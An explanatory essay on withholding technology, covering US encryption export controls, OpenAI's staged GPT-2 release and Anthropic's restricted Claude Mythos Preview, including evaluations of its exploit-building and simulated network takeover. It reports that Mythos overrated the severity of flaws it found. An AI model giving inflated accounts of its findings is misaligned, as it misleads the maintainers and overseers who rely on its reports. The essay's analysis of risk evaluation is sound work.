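An industry group, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of Hoffman and colleagues' study, but the advertisements they quote were public. It is harder to show that the advertisements won customers. The best example is Brokat, a German firm that sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. A government advisory panel reported in 1998 that Brokat had gone from almost nothing to half of the European Internet banking market in four years. Encryption made up at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so the firm had evidently used it to win the banks as customers and then sold them other things.

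Buyers also could not easily check such claims. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that customers could not tell how strong a product was. They sometimes chose foreign products over American ones that looked weaker, even though some of the foreign products were less secure than their makers claimed. The study also found that American software still dominated the world market.

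### What the controls protected

The government's fear had a real basis. Bulkeley reported that PGP had stopped police in Sacramento from reading a convicted paedophile's computer diary, and a police trainer had studied a fraudster who encrypted his real accounts with it. But export controls could not stop an American criminal from using an American program at home. PGP also protected people. Human rights workers taught activists in El Salvador and Guatemala to use it, and a writer in Thailand told Zimmermann that before rebels in Burma began encrypting their documents, captured ones had led to arrests and torture.

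Foreign spies and armies could get strong encryption without American help. By May 1999, Hoffman and colleagues had counted at least 167 foreign products that used it. PGP made it more convenient, and its source code may have taught people how to write such programs. A retired NSA official told Zimmermann in 2004 that the agency had worried about people learning from the code.

The controls did hold back ordinary use, which suited the NSA. Its interception equipment had a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and large numbers of even weakly encrypted messages would have made that harder. Diffie and Landau argue that the rules also reduced the use of cryptography inside the United States, where the law did not restrict it. Making separate domestic and foreign versions was expensive, so many firms built only what they could export.

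### The bill

Unlike anyone at Apple over the G4, Zimmermann risked prison. He had small children and told Johnson he worried about who would pay the mortgage if he went to jail. He called the experience "pretty miserable". The companies' losses are less certain. Representative Maria Cantwell estimated in 1993 that the controls could cost American software firms $6 billion to $9 billion a year in foreign sales, but she was introducing a bill to relax them.

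The government relaxed the controls in stages. In February 1996 the State Department exempted personal use, so that Americans could travel with encryption on their laptops, according to the *ITAR, AER, and Encryption Export Archive* of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigned against the controls. That December the Commerce Department took over most encryption exports, but the State Department's licensing staff moved with them, and the rules stayed strict. The government let companies export 56-bit products for two years to encourage them to develop systems whose keys the authorities could recover.

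The larger change came on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes a system in which officials reviewed products before sale, companies reported afterwards, and the government kept authority over sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armies and countries of concern. Netscape soon offered its 128-bit browser worldwide in 23 languages, according to InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser*.

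The weak ciphers outlasted the export rules. Many websites and browsers still contained code for export-grade keys in 2015, when researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website could trick them into setting up a secure connection with a 512-bit key, the old export limit for such keys, and then break it. FREAK worked against Apple's Safari browser, and the vulnerable websites included the NSA's own.

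## What happened when OpenAI held back GPT-2?

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, chose not to publish GPT-2, a program it had built that wrote English prose. No law prevented publication. Over the next nine months OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes and found almost no misuse. By then many newspaper readers had read that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release", although OpenAI's announcement had not said so.

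### What OpenAI wrote

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word and can therefore continue any passage a user types in. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages and announced it on 14 February in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It withheld the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as writing misleading news, impersonating others online, filling social media with abusive or faked posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away information such as passwords). It also withheld the training data and training code, but published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

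OpenAI called its decision to hold back GPT-2 an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that some researchers could rebuild the model and publish it, but thought that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do about later models.

OpenAI offered little evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous. It showed hand-picked samples, and it had retrained a copy on Amazon reviews to write reviews with a chosen star rating. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that his colleagues had "quickly discovered it's possible to generate malicious-esque content quite easily". But the program produced a reasonable sample only about half the time, even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. The danger was a reasonable guess, but OpenAI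 had not yet tested whether readers believed the text or whether the program would be cheaper for spammers than writing their own messages.

The announcement also advertised OpenAI's research. It described the samples as "unprecedented quality" and listed the records GPT-2 had broken, including a score of 70.7 per cent, up from 63.7, on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. It ended with a note that OpenAI was hiring. Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei co-wrote the announcement and later helped to found Anthropic, so some critics of Claude Mythos Preview accuse them of repeating a routine.

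### How the press arrived at "too dangerous"

OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they published nothing before an agreed time. The Next Web, a technology news site, called this normal practice. As a result, many stories appeared on the same day. *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), published in the *Independent* on 15 February, attributed the phrase to OpenAI. It quoted OpenAI at length, but none of the quotations called the program too dangerous. TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release* had the same phrase in its headline but a milder one underneath, that the program "could be dangerous in the wrong hands". Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator* went further, reporting that the researchers had decided to "pump the brakes on the research", although they had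 held back a model and were still recruiting people to build more.

The headline writers were right that OpenAI, fearing misuse, thought it too risky to release GPT-2 at the time, but they left out its uncertainty. According to The Next Web, OpenAI later explained that it could not be sure GPT-2 was safe but did not know it to be dangerous, and that its concern was with text generators in general. The Next Web blamed OpenAI for sending journalists an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of publishing such programs, and blamed the journalists for conflating the two. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, called the headline "overwrought", even though she found the program's text astoundingly humanlike.

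Clark kept telling people on Twitter that OpenAI had held back GPT-2 to start a conversation about how to assess such risks. But the "too dangerous to release" label had already drawn attention away from that goal, and most of the argument that followed was about the press coverage.

### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training. Larger versions generally wrote more coherent text. OpenAI released the four versions from smallest to largest. The sizes below are the corrected figures from its later reports; the February post gave the two smallest as 117 and 345 million.

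| 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Small enough for researchers to experiment with safely |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train something as good |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Partners had studied the risks, and several groups had rebuilt GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Little more convincing than the August version, and no strong evidence of misuse |

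In the meantime OpenAI chose four research organisations and shared the larger models with them under legal agreements, so that they could study misuse, bias and detection. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large AI models, recommended that a neutral board decide who gets early access, because testers the developer picks may fear losing access if they publish something unflattering.

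### Did readers believe it?

Two of OpenAI's partners, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain, showed people news stories that GPT-2 had written. In their first study, a person picked the best of GPT-2's attempts, as a propagandist might. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged the chosen stories credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles.

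In the follow-up study, the program produced the stories without a person's involvement. It wrote 300 stories at each of three model sizes, all starting from the first sentence of a *Times* report about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and a script removed stray advertisements. Two hundred readers per size each rated one story for believability, accuracy and clarity, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the version with 774 million scored 6.72 and the full model scored 6.91. Many readers complained that they could not follow the story's logic, and one noticed that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but nobody mentioned that a machine might have written the story. Kreps and McCain also found that readers explained away mistakes when a story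 seemed plausible.

OpenAI cited the small gap between the last two scores, which was not statistically significant, as a reason to release the full model. The argument is sound, but the gap was small partly because OpenAI had already published the 774-million-parameter version. A developer that releases a model in small enough steps can always say that the next one adds little, though the total increase may still be large. From 355 million parameters to the full model, the score rose by 0.84, four times the rise in the last step. The scores also only compared sizes of GPT-2 with each other, so they didn't measure how much a propagandist would gain by using the model instead of writing the stories himself.

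### Extremists and detectors

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California tested whether GPT-2 could generate extremist propaganda. They retrained copies of it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and had each one finish a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. Each copy's output used the vocabulary of its source material and mostly matched its views, although the white supremacist copy's output attacked Christianity at one point. Extremists could therefore have used GPT-2 to produce propaganda in quantity, but the experiment didn't address whether they were short of it.

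OpenAI also built a detector, which recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 articles on a website are machine-written, and the detector classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It would catch 95 of the 100 but wrongly flag 495 written by people, so only about one flag in six would be correct. OpenAI wrote in August that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. In this example, about nine flags in ten would then be correct.

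The detector did not lead to a solution. OpenAI had found that text from larger models was harder to detect and expected the trend to continue, which it did. In July 2023, OpenAI withdrew a later public detector because it was too inaccurate.

### The search for misuse

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, whose lead author was Irene Solaiman, reports that the company found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no malicious code or direct misuse. Those people showed little technical understanding.

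OpenAI thought the media attention in February had caused the discussion, which had died down by the middle of May. Calling GPT-2 dangerous may therefore have added to the risk of misuse by alerting people with bad intentions to a useful tool. The effect was small because none of them appeared able to use it.

OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring could detect amateurs on public forums but not intelligence agencies or serious criminals, who were the most likely to have the skill and money to misuse the model. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. "No strong evidence of misuse" was therefore a fair summary of what OpenAI could see, but weak evidence about the groups it had most reason to fear.

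### Did withholding work?

Students at two universities set out to rebuild the model. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, published a similar model in August, partly to prove that it could be done. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the original.

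Withholding the model therefore delayed public access to a comparable one by about six months. That delay mattered only for people who could not train their own, and OpenAI's monitoring suggested that those people were doing nothing with the smaller versions. A government could have trained one at any time. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that "motivated actors can still replicate results even if we choose not to release".

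OpenAI had hoped to encourage caution among laboratories, and a few other developers did follow its example, which may have mattered more than the delay. Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, decided against releasing the large version of its chatbot based on GPT-2. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger sizes of Grover, a model they had built to write and detect fake news, and gave researchers early access instead. But the Grover team also argued that publishing strong generators would help defenders, since their largest model was 92 per cent accurate at detecting text from Grover models. OpenAI replied that it would help attackers too, and that no detector was impenetrable.

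### Publicity stunt or rehearsal?

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. They said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. Matt Gardner, one of these researchers, complained that journalists had seen the results early while "no researchers that I know of got to see the large model". He concluded that OpenAI had inflated the story on purpose.

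The timing and the embargo show that OpenAI wanted coverage, as most research groups do. They don't show that it made up the concern to get coverage, which is what the accusation requires. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), the announcement had "catapulted" OpenAI into the public eye. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI that July. The headlines may have helped attract that money, but investors could also read the technical paper, and GPT-2 was a better language model than anyone had published before.

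Others objected that withholding the data and code made the results hard to check. Only well-funded laboratories could rebuild the model, so other researchers had to rely on OpenAI's account of what it did. This hindered researchers who had no plans to misuse the model. The Gradient, an online AI magazine, published an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model because it was too important to the field to hold back.

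Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, made the marginal-risk objection as a joke. He wrote that every new human can generate fake news too, and asked whether we should stop making babies. But OpenAI was worried about scale, and writing ten thousand false stories by hand takes many people. LeCun's objection still had some force in 2019, because someone had to separate GPT-2's usable stories from those with errors such as fires burning under water, a step that current models rarely need.

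The Gradient also printed a defence, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The better defence is that OpenAI was practising. If powerful models were coming, it made sense to work out the legal agreements, outside testing and monitoring with a model that could do little damage. OpenAI more or less said so in November. Others had released larger language models since August, so holding back GPT-2 no longer protected anybody, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to provide "a test case of a full staged release process".

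The public had been told that GPT-2 was dangerous and did not know that holding it back was a rehearsal, so when nothing terrible happened, the model became the standard example of a false alarm. In April 2026, after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a school newspaper columnist, Westemeier (2026), cited GPT-2 as the precedent.

### OpenAI's second thoughts

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has come to agree with much of the critics' view on openness. On 31 January 2025, a Reddit user asked whether OpenAI would release model weights, the parameters that let anyone run a model on their own computer. Altman replied, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here," and added that not all his colleagues agreed (quoted in Willison, 2025). He was talking about OpenAI's policy in general and did not mention GPT-2.

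That March, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once expected a sudden leap to world-changing AI. It said that anyone who expects such a leap can only practise for it by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and gave withholding GPT-2 as its example. It now expected gradual progress and preferred to learn by releasing its systems. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi quoted a harsher version of the passage, in which the caution was "disproportionate".

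Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, was furious, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage wrote on X that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap. He conceded that publishing the full model at once would probably have turned out fine, but said nobody knew that in February 2019. He feared that OpenAI wanted to require people who raise concerns to first produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

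Brundage's argument is stronger. A harmless outcome doesn't show that a precaution was foolish, just as an uneventful drive doesn't show that wearing a seat belt was foolish. The fair criticism of OpenAI is that it announced the precaution in February 2019 before it had done the tests. A few months of surveys and monitoring would have let it describe the danger accurately.

Willison (2024) reported that Clark, looking back on the episode, still stood by OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor the spread and abilities of AI systems. But he had become wary of giving governments power over the technology because he thought they would never give it back.

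### Did the threats of 2019 ever arrive?

The harms OpenAI feared arrived with later models, and in a different order of importance. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI wrote that misuse of its commercial models often took "different forms than we feared most". In May 2024 it reported closing accounts that covert campaigns in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used to write posts and comments, though it judged that none had reached a large audience through its tools. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had then stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. It had withheld GPT-2 over roughly that risk six years earlier, when its models were far worse at writing.

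Machine text has long been convincing without a human editor, and neither readers nor software can be expected to spot it reliably. But OpenAI's 2019 report correctly suggested, in passing, that schools might have to track how a text was written, because the words alone would not reveal it.

### Withholding becomes ordinary

OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3. In 2020 it offered the model through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI later explained this choice to a US government agency by quoting its reasons at the time, one of which was that sales would help fund its research and its work on safety and policy. Holding back GPT-2 had earned OpenAI nothing directly, but with GPT-3 the safest arrangement was also the one customers paid for. Since then, outsiders have found it much harder to tell whether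 a model is being held back out of caution or for business reasons.

OpenAI also limited access to DALL·E 2, which draws images from a written description. In April 2022 it opened the model to a small group and started a waiting list, citing the risk of deceptive and explicit images. It dropped the waiting list that September, a month after Stability AI had published Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. People did use image generators to make fake intimate pictures of real women, and in January 2024 such pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on X. Journalists traced some of them to a group that used Microsoft's hosted tool, so keeping the model on the company's own computers had not been enough to prevent misuse. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* points to the leak that cut short Stable Diffusion's staged release and concludes that developers need safety measures and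 protection against leaks during such a release.

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, only to approved researchers, to prevent misuse. Somebody leaked the weights within about ten days. Hobbyists and universities quickly built cheap chatbots on them, and there was little sign of the widespread abuse that some people had predicted. In July Meta released the next version for almost anyone to use, including businesses, which suggests that Meta saw little value in the restriction.

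The warning held up best for voice cloning. Meta described a speech generator called Voicebox in June 2023 and kept the model and code private because of the potential for misuse. In March 2024 OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording, and limited it to a few partners, citing the risk of impersonation in an election year. That January, voters in New Hampshire had already received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The political consultant behind the calls had used another company's product. The danger was real, but one firm's restraint did little to reduce it while competitors sold voice cloning to the public.

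In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of a new language model for the first time since GPT-2. Altman had postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests, a delay that few people outside the industry noticed. OpenAI's researchers retrained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They found that it still fell short of the level the company classed as high risk, and OpenAI published the model. Unlike with GPT-2, OpenAI ran the tests before it judged how dangerous the model was.

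## Was Claude Mythos as dangerous as Anthropic said?

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of how well it could find software flaws and turn them into working attacks. Outside testers confirmed that it was much better than earlier models at building attacks. They were less sure that it was much better at finding flaws, since publicly available models already found a great many. Mythos also overrated the severity of the flaws it found, though probably not by enough to make Anthropic's main claim false.

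### The claim and the terms of access

Anthropic wrote on 7 April that only the most skilled people could still find and exploit software flaws better than AI models. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, with almost no human steering. The company expected other developers to have similar models soon and warned that the effects on economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

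Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos, like OpenAI's of GPT-2, did not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release". Anthropic ruled out general sale of this model, but it wanted customers eventually to use equally capable models at scale. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test those safeguards on a weaker model. It also published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published one for a model it was not selling.

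The organisations with access formed Project Glasswing, whose members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. They could use the model to search for flaws in their own products and in open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which it would charge $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

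Volunteers could apply too, but they did not always get access. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data-transfer program with an estimated 30 billion installations, in products from phones to cars. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) recounted that he signed a contract for access, waited for weeks, and finally accepted when somebody who already had the model offered to scan curl for him.

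In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it moved existing members into one tier of a larger programme, where security professionals apply for the level of access their work needs.

### What stood behind "thousands"

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic's security researchers published a technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They explained that contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them. If that rate held for the remaining findings, the researchers wrote, Anthropic would have more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. The announcement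 stated the thousands as fact and omitted this condition.

Outsiders could check very little of this. More than 99 per cent of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and anyone who later sees the file can recalculate the code to confirm that the file has not changed. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that a hash does not show what a file contains, and that the file could be empty.

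The security writer Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was withholding the data others would need to assess its claim. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, objected that Anthropic had not said how often the model raised false alarms. This matters because a tool that reports a thousand real flaws among a hundred thousand false ones is nearly useless to a defender. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the flaws themselves, but that reason did not apply to the false alarm rate.

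Carlini and colleagues had a partial answer. They had looked mainly for memory errors, where a program reads or writes the wrong part of a computer's memory, because a standard testing tool can confirm them. They reported no false positives among the flaws this tool had checked in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. But many serious flaws are logic errors, such as accepting the wrong password, which the tool cannot confirm. Anthropic did not publish an overall figure until 22 May, when it reported that 9.4 per cent of the serious flaws people had checked were false positives.

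### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A flaw is a weakness in a program, and an exploit is a working way of using that weakness, for instance to take control of a computer. Defenders can fix the flaws they find. They have less need for exploits, though an exploit proves that a flaw is real. Attackers need both, so a jump in the ability to build exploits is more worrying than a jump in the ability to find flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the jump in exploit-building as one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting access.

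Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's next-best model, on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview built 181 and got part of the way in 29 more attempts. The test copy of Firefox lacked the sandbox that normally contains an attack on the browser, so these exploits alone would not have worked on an ordinary computer. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had also built an exploit that got past a browser's sandbox, but it published only a hash of that exploit.

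In another test, the researchers ran the models on about 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash they could cause on a scale from one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control of the program, on ten targets.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do this. Carlini and colleagues attributed the ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning. If they are right, any developer that builds a good enough programming model will also build a capable hacking tool, which supports Anthropic's prediction that others would soon catch up.

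The flaws Anthropic showcased are weaker evidence of danger. It emphasized a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. According to the technical account, this flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit. The model failed to build a working exploit for another showcased flaw, in software that keeps a cloud service's customers separate from one another. Both cases show that the model could find errors people had overlooked for years.

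The cost of the search also depends on how one counts it. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost less than $50. But that was one of a thousand runs, which together cost nearly $20,000. Anthropic gave both figures and pointed out that the smaller one makes sense only in hindsight.

### What outside testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the best independent evaluation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

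Each of those challenges tests a single skill, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true rate between about 7 and 65 per cent. But even one complete run shows that the model can do the whole sequence without help, which matters more than the exact rate when deciding whether to label it dangerous.

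The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it, it had none of the usual security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once somebody had given it access to their network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial part. In later testing, the version given to Glasswing members completed this simulation too, again in 3 of 10 attempts.

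Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most of the benchmarks test how well a model builds exploits. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, was about three months ahead.

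Some critics argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good, so the alarm was unjustified. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to confusion over versions. Several published scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that performed about as well as GPT-5.5, while the Glasswing members had a much stronger one. Other comparisons used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

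Seven months is a real but short lead. If the trend had continued, the best models would have reached the level of Mythos Preview by about November 2026. Anthropic itself forecast in June that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. On either estimate, withholding the model could only give defenders more time to fix flaws, so the benefit depended largely on how fast they fixed them.

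Epoch AI was far less certain about finding flaws. Its count of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations in May was more than three and a half times the 2025 level. But Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million of free use, and OpenAI was paying for a similar effort. Older models might have found the same flaws with as much spending. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered, which saves people time.

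### From candidate to patch

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and published counts for each stage from report to fix. A candidate is anything the model reported. People check some of the candidates, tell the maintainers, and wait for a fix. The first column below comes from Anthropic's update of 22 May and covers only flaws that the model itself rated high or critical. The second comes from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) and covers flaws of every severity, including some found by other Claude models.

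| Stage | 22 May 2026, rated high or critical | 2 November 2026, every severity |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Judged real and also high or critical | 1,094 | not given |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

Some reports counted at one stage were not counted at the stage before, because Anthropic sent them straight to maintainers without an outside check. It did so for 3,225 of the 5,087 reports in November and warned that these might include false positives.

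Supporters and critics can both cite the November figures accurately by using different denominators. Of the 6,376 findings that people checked, 94 per cent were real. Fewer than 2 per cent of all 37,966 candidates had led to a fix, but most candidates had not been checked, so nobody knows whether they are real. Of the flaws reported to maintainers, 12 per cent had been patched, and some maintainers had only just received the report.

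None of these percentages on its own measures how dangerous the model is. The share judged real measures the model's accuracy, but Anthropic sends the most serious-looking findings for checking first, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The share patched mostly measures how fast people fix the flaws. Slow patching makes the model less impressive as a defensive tool but more alarming as an offensive one, because an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws before they are fixed.

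Anthropic also defines "real" generously. It counts a finding as a true positive if the flaw exists, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer declines to fix it because it would almost never matter. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though it lags behind the findings.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, audited the public ledger in which Anthropic lists its findings. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat his count. In June, his *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found only 27 fixed flaws in the ledger. Garrity calculated that at its early pace Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all of its candidate flaws. The backlog of unreported candidates grew from about 21,000 in May to nearly 33,000 in November.

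In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, his September audit, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixed flaws. That was 0.8 per cent of the 26,153 candidates Anthropic then claimed, but 7 per cent of the 2,736 findings in the ledger. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the number fixed, and in 18 cases the maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity doubted the 91.4 per cent accuracy Anthropic claimed at the time.

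He also found that Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 patched flaws while its ledger listed 202 as fixed. Part of the gap may exist because Anthropic withholds a flaw's details for a while after a patch comes out so that users can install it. But Garrity's suspicion was partly justified. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings.

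### How serious were the flaws?

People further from Anthropic also rated the flaws as less serious. In April the contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model on 89 per cent of 198 reports. By 22 May people had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed that rating for 62 per cent. Garrity then looked at flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model had put 91.5 per cent of them in the top two grades, while the maintainers had put 51.3 per cent there.

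The 198 reports probably came from the top of the list, where critical flaws are easiest to recognize, which would explain the high agreement in April. Maintainers know how people use their software, and so whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, but they may also prefer not to call their own mistakes critical. Garrity complained that Anthropic does not publish the measurements behind its ratings, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. His figures cast some doubt on Epoch AI's view that judging severity was one of the model's strengths.

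The claim of thousands of high-severity flaws was probably true, although in April Anthropic had checked fewer than 200. Even if 9 per cent of the 6,202 serious-looking candidates in May were false and maintainers downgraded the others as often as they did in Garrity's sample, a little over 3,000 would remain before removing duplicates. Anthropic's own estimate was nearly 3,900.

The Glasswing members reported finding more than 10,000 further serious flaws in their own software by late May. Outsiders cannot audit that number.

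### One flaw in curl

Stenberg supplied the most quoted evidence against the April claim. The scan of curl covered 178,000 lines of code and produced five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of checking, Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was a bug with no security risk. Epoch AI counts all four as false positives, which slightly understates the model's accuracy. The report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, nearly all of them real.

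Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found flaws meaningfully better than earlier tools. Three other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He added that curl was a single project and that Mythos might do much better on others.

Stenberg's result is good evidence about marginal risk in a program that good AI tools have already searched, but few programs are in that position. He wrote that any project that had never used such tools would probably find a huge number of flaws, and that Mythos would find them "and so will many of the others". He agreed that AI had made flaws much easier to find, but disagreed with Anthropic over whether Mythos was special.

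However, his post set off a wave of searching, and curl's June release fixed a record 18 security flaws. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that four were of medium severity and the others low. AISLE, which sells a rival flaw-finding system, claimed credit for finding six of the 18 and credited users of Anthropic's models with one.

One of the six flaws AISLE found had been in curl since 2001, so it was there when Mythos Preview scanned the code in May. It involved how curl reuses network connections, and the model missed it even though that area was on the scan's list of areas covered. AISLE has an interest in publicizing this, but the curl team accepted and fixed the flaw.

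### Did Stenberg change his mind?

In September an Anthropic researcher, Luna Tong, reported a far worse flaw in curl, found with the company's new scanning service. Stenberg had published only two high-severity flaws since 2021, the latest in October 2023. He brought the next release forward by two weeks to fix this one (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). In *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026), he called it one of the worst in a long time, though he thought the chance of a successful attack was slim.

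This was an impressive find in a program that so many tools had searched. But Stenberg did not know which model the service used and only presumed that AI was involved. The find therefore shows that Anthropic's tools had become very good by September, though it is little evidence of whether Mythos Preview was better than its rivals in April.

Then the service sent him 45 reports in one email on 5 November. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg) he sorted them into 5 security flaws, all of low severity, 36 ordinary bugs and 3 that were not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg thought the reports were high in quality but far too often labelled bugs as vulnerabilities. He wondered whether to stay in the programme if the findings remained so trivial.

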